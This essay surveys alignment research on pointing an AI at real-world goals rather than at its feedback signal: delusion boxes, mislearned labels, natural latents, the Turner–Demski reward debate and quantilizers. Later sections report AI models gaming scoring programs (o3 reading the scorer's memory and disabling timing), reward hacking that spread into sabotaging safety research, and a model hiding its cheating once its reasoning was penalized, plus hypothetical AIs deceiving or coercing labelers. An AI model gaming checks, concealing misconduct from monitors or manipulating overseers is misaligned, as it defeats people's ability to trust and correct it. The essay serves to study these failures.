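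Demski took the problem from a research agenda that his institute published in 2016. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, he uses the example of building bridges to compare three ways to teach an AI a goal about the world.

### Judging by the camera

In the first design, engineers collect camera footage and train a neural network classifier to pick out the clips that show successful bridge-building. The AI then looks for plans that would score well with this classifier.

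An observation-utility agent that scores possible futures only by their camera footage has a motive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera instead of building a bridge. A good enough video scores as well as the real bridge and takes much less work.

The engineers can add negative examples, such as clips of somebody putting a television in front of the camera. The classifier may then reject televisions but still accept a painted backdrop. Demski compares this to punishing a reward maximizer for tampering, since the engineers would again have to think of every trick in advance. If a fake matches real footage pixel for pixel, no classifier that sees only footage can tell the two apart.

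### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a general version of the video trick. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent, and changes what the agent observes according to a program that the agent writes. A reward maximizer can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise earn an average reward of $\bar r$, it will start using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes

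$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will therefore switch once it is more than two-thirds sure.

An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result will use the box to display that result, and an agent that tries to predict its observations will use it to feed itself a predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, and only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Their arguments for these claims are mostly informal.

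Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, found a way out by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he was satisfied because of that belief about the world. A film on television would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs. Hibbard's agent works in a similar way. It first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of that model:

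$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history of actions and observations, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states. $P(z \mid h,q)$ is the probability of those states given what the agent did and saw. The actions matter because an agent that remembers switching on a delusion box knows that its later observations carry little information about the world.

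In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses a hidden true-or-false value, which it infers from two related values it can see. Each step has a 1 percent chance of a random disturbance, so the agent has to keep observing them. It could replace its observations with any others, but Hibbard proves that it doesn't, because it would then lose track of the hidden value and expect a lower score.

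The argument depends on the disturbance, because in a world without randomness, an agent with a perfect model could predict everything without looking and would have no reason to protect its view. The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and uses it to dry their hair.

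Demski splits the delusion box problem into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, the agent's model correctly represents the box as a source of false observations, so a utility function based on the model gives the agent no reason to enter. The hard problem is to guarantee that an agent avoids every "generalized delusion box" when nobody can give it a perfect model of the real world.

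The 2016 agenda sketched a partial defense, using the example of an AI whose goal is to put a sandwich in a room. The AI compares states of the world by a few learned features, chosen because they predict what it will observe next. A photograph of a sandwich gets different features from a real one, because moving the camera would expose it. A perfect delusion box might get the same features as a real sandwich, because no later action would expose the box. But just before the AI entered the box, it could have looked around and found no sandwich. If the features can change only slowly, the state inside the box must resemble that earlier moment, so it can't closely resemble a room with a sandwich. The agenda left the idea for others to formalize and test.

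Basing the utility function on a model doesn't remove the AI's motive to manipulate people. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* therefore proposes scoring every future by the values people hold at the start. It also proposes counting only the people alive then, so that the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

### When the labels are part of the world

Hibbard assumes that an algorithm can match a designer's description, such as a person's name and photograph, to the right part of the learned model. Demski's second design learns the match from examples. The AI first builds a model of the world with prediction as its only aim. It then watches footage of scenes with and without bridge-building and infers what is physically happening in each. People label the scenes, and a classifier learns to reproduce the labels from the state of the model instead of from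 the footage.

This is an improvement because the classifier might now reject a trick that no training example covered, and do so for the right reason, which is that the plan doesn't include building a bridge. The design also copes with changes in the AI's understanding of physics, because the AI can retrain the classifier on the old examples whenever its model changes, without new labels.

But the labeling also happens in the world, so a good model will include it. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 10 of them wrong. The intended concept, "a bridge gets built", fits 990 labels, while the concept "the scenes these people labeled as bridges" fits all 1,000. After a second batch of 1,000 with the same error rate, the totals are 1,980 and 2,000. If people made no mistakes, the two concepts would fit the labels equally well.

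A preference for simple concepts only delays the problem. Suppose the learner favors short descriptions, as AIXI does, and allows for a 1 percent error rate in the labels. The intended concept then falls behind by

$$990\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 10\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 81 \text{ bits}$$

for every 1,000 scenes, because the other concept predicts each label with certainty. If the concept about labels takes 200 more bits to describe, it is still behind after 2,000 scenes but ahead after 3,000.

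More negative examples can't rule out the concept about labels. People can label a video of a bridge "not a bridge", which counts against the concept "the camera shows a bridge". But to count against the concept about labels, a scene would need both labels at once. A commenter on Demski's post asked whether this was ordinary overfitting, as when an AI that practices the piano in a green room learns that the room has to be green. Practicing in a blue room would correct that mistake, but every example in the second design comes with a label.

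An AI with the wrong concept would try to produce scenes that get the label, whatever they contain. It might deceive or coerce the people who do the labeling. Another commenter imagined it creating things that would hack the brain of any human who saw them, even with no humans left alive.

### Letting people judge the concepts

In Demski's third design, people give feedback on the AI's candidate concepts as well as on scenes. He isn't sure exactly how this should work. In one version, people classify imaginary scenes, including some in worlds where nobody is judging whether anyone has built a bridge. The table compares people's answers with what each concept would predict.

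| Scene | People's answer | "The camera shows a bridge" | "There is a bridge" | "These people labeled it a bridge" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real bridge in front of the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video of a bridge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pier that someone mislabels | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Imaginary bridge in a world with no people or cameras | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last row gives the intended concept an advantage it doesn't have with real scenes. Suppose people judge 1,000 imaginary scenes, half of them with bridges, and again make 10 mistakes. The intended concept fits 990 answers. The concept about labels fits only about 500, because nobody in those worlds has labeled anything. This works as long as the classifier's only input is the imaginary world. If the learner can also use information about the session in which people answer its questions, "whatever these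 people answer" again fits all 1,000 answers.

People also have to understand what they are judging. The imaginary scenes are states of the AI's model, which may be nothing like a picture or a sentence, so something has to translate them into a form people can understand, a problem Demski calls "its own pandora's box". If the translation leaves out an important fact, people will approve of the wrong thing.

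John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives an example in a 2020 post also titled *The Pointers Problem*. An AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures show it only if the news has covered it. The person ranks the worlds with reported genocides low but doesn't notice the unreported genocides. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

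### Values about things nobody observes

Wentworth argues that people's values are about latent variables, quantities that a model infers but never observes. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches their eyes. In his formal version, a person chooses the action with the highest expected value of $u(X)$, where $X$ is the set of variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of those variables are latent. A person with a missing friend wants the friend to be happy, not just to believe that the friend is happy, even though they may never find out.

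Watching what people do can't fully reveal what they value. Someone may care about the happiness of a stranger whose life they will never affect, and none of their choices would show it. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee every consequence and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted the models of premodern people.

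Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. An AI that uses the person's model may predict badly, but the things the person values may not appear in a better model.

Demski calls this ontology mismatch and illustrates it with depression in his own *The Pointers Problem*. People talk about depression as a single hidden cause of several symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, a model that links every pair needs ten links. A model with one hidden variable needs only five, which makes it convenient to use even though the hidden variable may not exist.

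Suppose people can only think in terms of the simpler model, while an AI understands all ten links and has no variable for depression. The AI should be able to treat the symptoms better than anyone. But if its goal is to change a variable its model lacks, it may just convince people that they are cured. If it adopts their model instead, it loses the knowledge of the links that helped it treat the symptoms.

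### Translation or trust

Demski reads Wentworth as proposing to find the most faithful translation between the two models and have the AI serve the translated values. Demski thinks this is nearly right. There may be no good translation, in which case he wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available. He also doubts that the people being helped have strong reasons to want a translation.

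He proposes that the AI use models that, according to human beliefs, track the things people care about. People can believe that a model's estimates of depression are accurate without understanding the model. They might trust it more than themselves, as they might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. The model qualifies if people have reason to expect its estimates to match the facts. If its estimates instead had to agree with people's own, the AI could meet that target by fooling them.

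This handles the mismatch better than a forced translation, but it relies on people judging correctly whom to trust. A capable AI could influence that judgment, so the proposal still needs protection against manipulation.

People may not always know what they would want if they had a better model of the world. Demski imagines a community whose members say they are honest, work hard and don't murder relatives because this pleases the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop every rule that depended on ghosts, or try to work out which rules they would have adopted anyway. Demski thinks they would need philosophical help, and that an AI shouldn't take their first reaction as their true values. A commenter replied that most people's values don't depend on any single belief like this, so people would go on protecting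 their families even if such a belief proved false.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post questioned the idea that a person has one fixed model. On the reviewer's account, a person starts with beliefs spread over many possible models. Each model can add detail to the same basic picture of the world, and the person's values refer to that picture, so the values make sense in every model. The AI would take over the person's starting beliefs along with the values. It could still do better than the person because it would have other sources of information and more computing power.

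### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can count on a translation. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants a guarantee that someone could compute her variable from Bob's, whichever one he uses. The theorem assumes that both variables satisfy a condition called mediation, which for Alice is

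$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda^A.$$

Once Alice knows $\Lambda^A$, learning about $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$. She has her guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy,

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2),$$

so that either part alone is enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. A measurement in either of two distant regions reveals it, and once you know it, the details of one region tell you almost nothing about the other.

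The conditions are sufficient because anything that can be computed from either part alone is information the two parts share, and Bob's variable must contain all the information they share. The conditions are necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so Alice's variable must be computable from each.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and ask whether the first batch has more heads or tails. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

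If Alice is a person, Bob is an AI, and the person's concept of a tree is a natural latent, then the AI's model contains enough information to reconstruct that concept, even if the AI has no variable for trees. But the theorem assumes that the person and the AI divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them, and a more capable AI may make better predictions than the person does.

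Natural latents don't always exist. Depression, as Demski describes it, seems to fail both conditions for one. If poor sleep directly causes fatigue, the two remain correlated even when you know how depressed someone is. Neither symptom alone shows whether a person is depressed. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the kind of case Demski worries about most.

Even when a translation exists, somebody has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell are hopeful because minds often seem to arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could mean. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognize.

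A commenter on Wentworth's post asked why an advanced AI wouldn't understand what people mean, and another answered that understanding isn't enough. Suppose an AI's goal is to have someone press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still provide a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

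## Whether feedback can teach the goal rather than the signal

An AI that serves human values has to learn them from feedback, but Demski doubts that feedback on its outputs is enough. Feedback always comes from some physical process, such as a scoring box or a person pressing a button. A system that accurately models this process will predict the feedback at least as well as an equally competent system that has learned what people meant by it. Training selects for whatever fits the feedback, so it cannot select against the system that models the process.

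Suppose the parcel robot learns from its scoring box, and dust sometimes settles on the box's camera, so the box misses some parcels. On clean days, a robot that predicts "the number the box prints" and one that predicts "the number of parcels sorted" will match the scores equally well. On dusty days, the first will correctly expect a low score and the second will be wrong. The bridge labels had the same flaw, because "the scenes these people labeled as bridges" fitted every label.

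In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda he published in November 2020, Demski extends the argument to manipulation. A system that assumed people's values are whatever their feedback indicates would believe what the drugged Ruth told it, and it would predict her feedback very well. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make a similar argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If designers send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

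The argument is about what feedback can rule out, so it doesn't show that a trained system will pursue the signal. If both robots fit the feedback equally well, something else about training must determine which one the engineers get.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Demski's first post that the problem rests on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. Dewey had written that reinforcement learners maximize expected reward "by definition". Turner saw reward as a tool for shaping a network. When an action leads to reward, training strengthens whatever inside the network produced the action, which need not involve any thought of reward. Turner was confident that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they prefer, could instill good values if developers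 did it skillfully.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the parcel robot edits its box with probability $p$ and otherwise sorts, and the box prints 100 for editing and 10 for sorting. A single adjustable number $z$ in the robot's network sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A simple training method moves $z$, on average, in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,[100p + 10(1-p)] = 90\,p(1-p).$$

The average push toward editing is 22.5 if the robot edits half the time, but only about 0.00009 if it edits once in a million days. A robot that edits so rarely would almost certainly go 1,000 days without trying the edit, and every update in that time would strengthen sorting. The robot never compares the two printouts. The average push still points toward editing, as Demski would expect, but it nearly vanishes if the robot gets into the habit of sorting first.

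Demski agreed that it is false to explain wireheading by saying that reinforcement learners seek control of their reward by definition. He was concerned that no feedback counts against a system that does seek control. Turner replied that the timing of rewards may matter more than what they reward. An agent might come to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its training. If those values already produce the rewarded actions, a later tendency to seek reward may get almost no reinforcement.

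Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. Some theory of large neural networks suggests that training changes them in a nearly linear way, so a piece of data pushes the network in much the same direction whether it comes early or late. He thought this more plausible for language models than for reinforcement learning. Turner answered that the argument seemed to prove too much, because an AI that cared about diamonds could find out about its training and set its own learning rate to zero, and later feedback could not change what it cared about.

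They also disagreed about what training selects. Demski pictures training as selecting among hypotheses about where the feedback comes from, which suits a system that learns a model of its reward and plans with it. Turner pictures training as strengthening tendencies that contribute to rewarded actions, which can happen even if those tendencies don't predict anything about reward.

The exchange ended without agreement. Demski agreed that developers might avoid some failures by fixing certain values early, before a system can model its own training, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools based on this. He also defended working out what to teach before deciding how to teach it. Developers who skip that step might train an AI on examples of leaving its reward circuitry alone and not notice that none of the examples cover manipulating people.

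### Trained models that cheat

Language models now provide some evidence on this dispute. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how models from several developers cheated on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the software measure the running time.

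An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on a large set of software tasks called HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates may be higher, since METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

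Not knowing what the user wanted doesn't explain all of this. After o3 planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. When told that the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thinks the model could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

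The model receives no reward during METR's tests. METR therefore treats the cheating as something the model learned in training and carried over to similar tasks, which fits Turner's account of reward as a source of habits. But a model that had learned to pursue high scores wherever it finds a scoring program would behave the same way. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations with a task in which a familiar trick lowers the score and an unfamiliar one raises it. A model acting from habit would use the familiar trick, while a model pursuing the score would look for the unfamiliar one.

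In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining on text and fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and cautions that the result may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. This is roughly what we would expect if Turner is right, but it doesn't show that early values would survive in a system that understood its training and could benefit from tampering with it.

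### The same rewards with different lessons

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

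The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt telling the model that such cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The scoring was the same in both cases, so what the model learned depended on what the cheating meant in context as well as on the rewards. If cheating breaks the rules, training that reinforces it may also reinforce a general willingness to break rules.

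This supports Turner's claim that a network doesn't simply adopt reward as its aim. It gives less support to the hope that skillful feedback will instill the intended goal, because the model in the second case still exploited the scoring program instead of solving the problems. The prompt changed how far the bad behavior generalized, but the feedback still rewarded cheating.

### Penalizing what the model writes

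Developers could try to catch cheating with a monitor and penalize it. METR warns that this would also reward cheating the monitor cannot detect. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and fixing those flaws, without punishing the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for cheating accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number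 unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

The penalty made the model's reasoning look better without making its solutions more honest. Demski's argument predicts this, since the feedback couldn't distinguish a model that didn't cheat from one that cheated without writing about it. The model need not have planned to hide anything, because training could have suppressed the words that drew the penalty without reducing the cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried, in rare cases during training, to game its grading.

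### Judging a state from somewhere else

MONA changed the feedback by keeping outcomes out of the overseer's approval. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed another change, decoupled feedback, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a state is only by being in it, so if that state corrupts the reward signal, the agent has no other report to compare it with. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one, for example by reading about it or asking someone.

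Ruth praises the drug only when she is on it. Suppose the AI asks her about life on the drug three times, once while she is drugged. She condemns it twice and praises it once, so the majority of her answers reflect what she really wants. More generally, suppose at most $q$ states produce false reports and the AI receives reports about each state from at least $2q+1$ different states. At least $q+1$ of those reports are then true, so the majority is correct.

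This gives the AI evidence against the drug, which ordinary feedback would not do. But the vote works only because the designers assume that each state has one true value and that few states produce false reports. Without the first assumption, the goal could be "whatever Ruth says at the time", which fits all three answers. The second assumption fails if the AI can drug Ruth before most of its questions, or if she holds a mistaken belief in every state. Decoupled feedback therefore helps most when corruption is local and people can say in advance how far it might spread.

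### Choosing from the top tenth

In his third post, Demski instead accepts that the AI's estimates of value will contain errors and limits how hard the AI exploits them. He builds on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution, a way of picking plans at random that people expect to be reasonably safe, such as imitating what a person might do. It ranks the plans by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of the distribution, instead of taking the best one.

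Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the trusted distribution, and let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the estimate overstates the plan's true value, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the average overestimate under $D$ is at most $c$. The quantilizer discards the plans outside the top fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so no plan becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as before. If $Q(a)$ is the new probability, then

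$$\sum_a Q(a)\,e(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\sum_a D(a)\,e(a) \;\le\; \frac{c}{f}.$$

With $c = 0.01$ and $f = 0.1$, the expected overestimate is at most 0.1.

Suppose the AI has 1,000 equally likely plans for helping Ruth, and ten of them involve manipulating her. The AI scores those ten at 1, though they are worth 0, and scores every other plan correctly. The average overestimate is 10/1,000, or 0.01. An AI that maximizes its score will pick one of the ten. A quantilizer that picks from the top 100 has a one in ten chance of doing so, which equals the bound. If it picked from the top ten instead, the bound would rise to 1, and it would be certain to manipulate her.

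The main advantage of a quantilizer is that its designers only need to know that bad plans are rare in the trusted distribution, not which plans are bad. The drawback is weaker performance, because a quantilizer usually does not choose the best honest plan either.

### Learning which distribution to trust

Somebody has to supply the trusted distribution, but when a capable AI does unfamiliar work, people may not know which one is safe. The AI could learn it from their feedback, but it would have to search through many candidate distributions for one that fits, and searching hard may turn up one that only looks safe. Demski's solution is to quantilize that search too. This requires a trusted distribution over distributions, which the AI also has to learn, and so on without end.

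The idea came out of a conversation with Lawrence Chan, who described the strategy of "going meta", which means handing each unsolved learning problem to another learner, and was mostly suspicious of it. Demski wanted to see what would happen if an AI did this at every level at once. It would learn a single trusted distribution for all the levels, a general sense of which ways of solving problems are "non-fishy". At first it would barely optimize and mostly ask people questions. As their answers settled the most important uncertainties, it could optimize harder.

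Demski introduced this as "a fairly hopeless idea" and worried mainly about whether people could provide the feedback. At the lowest level, people judge plans. At the second, they judge whether a distribution contains only plans that the AI evaluates correctly. At the third, they judge distributions over those distributions. To assess even one distribution, they would have to look at typical and unusual members, check that the sample was representative, and check that the code producing it was not pursuing its own goal. Demski thought this would take a massive advance in tools for understanding what AI systems are doing.

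### The 2020 versions

*Learning Normativity* turned the idea into a formal model. Each candidate in the model includes an answer to the task, a rule for scoring other candidates and a trusted distribution over them. The quantilizer takes the scoring rule from one candidate and the trusted distribution from another, and uses them to select a new candidate. This process repeats until the mix of candidates stops changing.

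Candidates can also inspect one another's code, so people can give feedback on how a candidate reaches its answers as well as on the answers. Demski calls this process-level feedback and offers it in reply to the argument about feedback on outputs. People could penalize a candidate for treating the reward button as the source of value, even if it predicted every reward correctly. Google's accidental penalty shows how this can go wrong when the feedback applies only to what a model writes. Demski acknowledges that people would need powerful tools to see the reasoning itself.

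A month later, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski tried to fix two flaws in the model. The system could not reconsider what people had meant by their feedback. Harmful candidates in the first round could also introduce subtle faults into their successors and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to correct.

In the new version, each candidate is a system that answers questions, including questions about how to judge other candidates. People supply the first trusted distribution and the first scoring rule, which takes their feedback literally. The candidates supply the distributions and rules for later rounds, and may interpret the same feedback more intelligently. Because the first round always follows the literal feedback, people should be able to correct the system by adding feedback and rerunning the process.

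To make this practical, Demski borrowed from Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. After each round of quantilization, the system trains a faster approximation of the result and starts the next round from it. But people would have to add feedback along the way, and after several rounds the system might ignore it because it was sure they were mistaken.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee that made quantilizers attractive. If the first trusted distribution carries a 0.01 chance of catastrophe, picking from its top tenth raises that chance to at most 0.1. If the next round starts from a distribution with a 0.1 chance, the upper limit rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. Demski hoped that each round might improve at recognizing catastrophes by enough to keep the total risk small, but he could not show that it would.

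His other doubt was about randomness. One badly chosen scoring rule can select bad candidates, which supply worse rules to the next round, and the process may settle on values that are consistent but wrong. Suppose only one candidate in 1,000 fits people's feedback well enough to keep the process on course, while one in 100 leads to some other stable set of values. The quantilizer would have to pick from the top 0.001 of a distribution with a 0.01 chance of catastrophe. The upper bound on its own chance of catastrophe would be 0.01 divided by 0.001, or 10, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. By the end of 2020, Demski had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.
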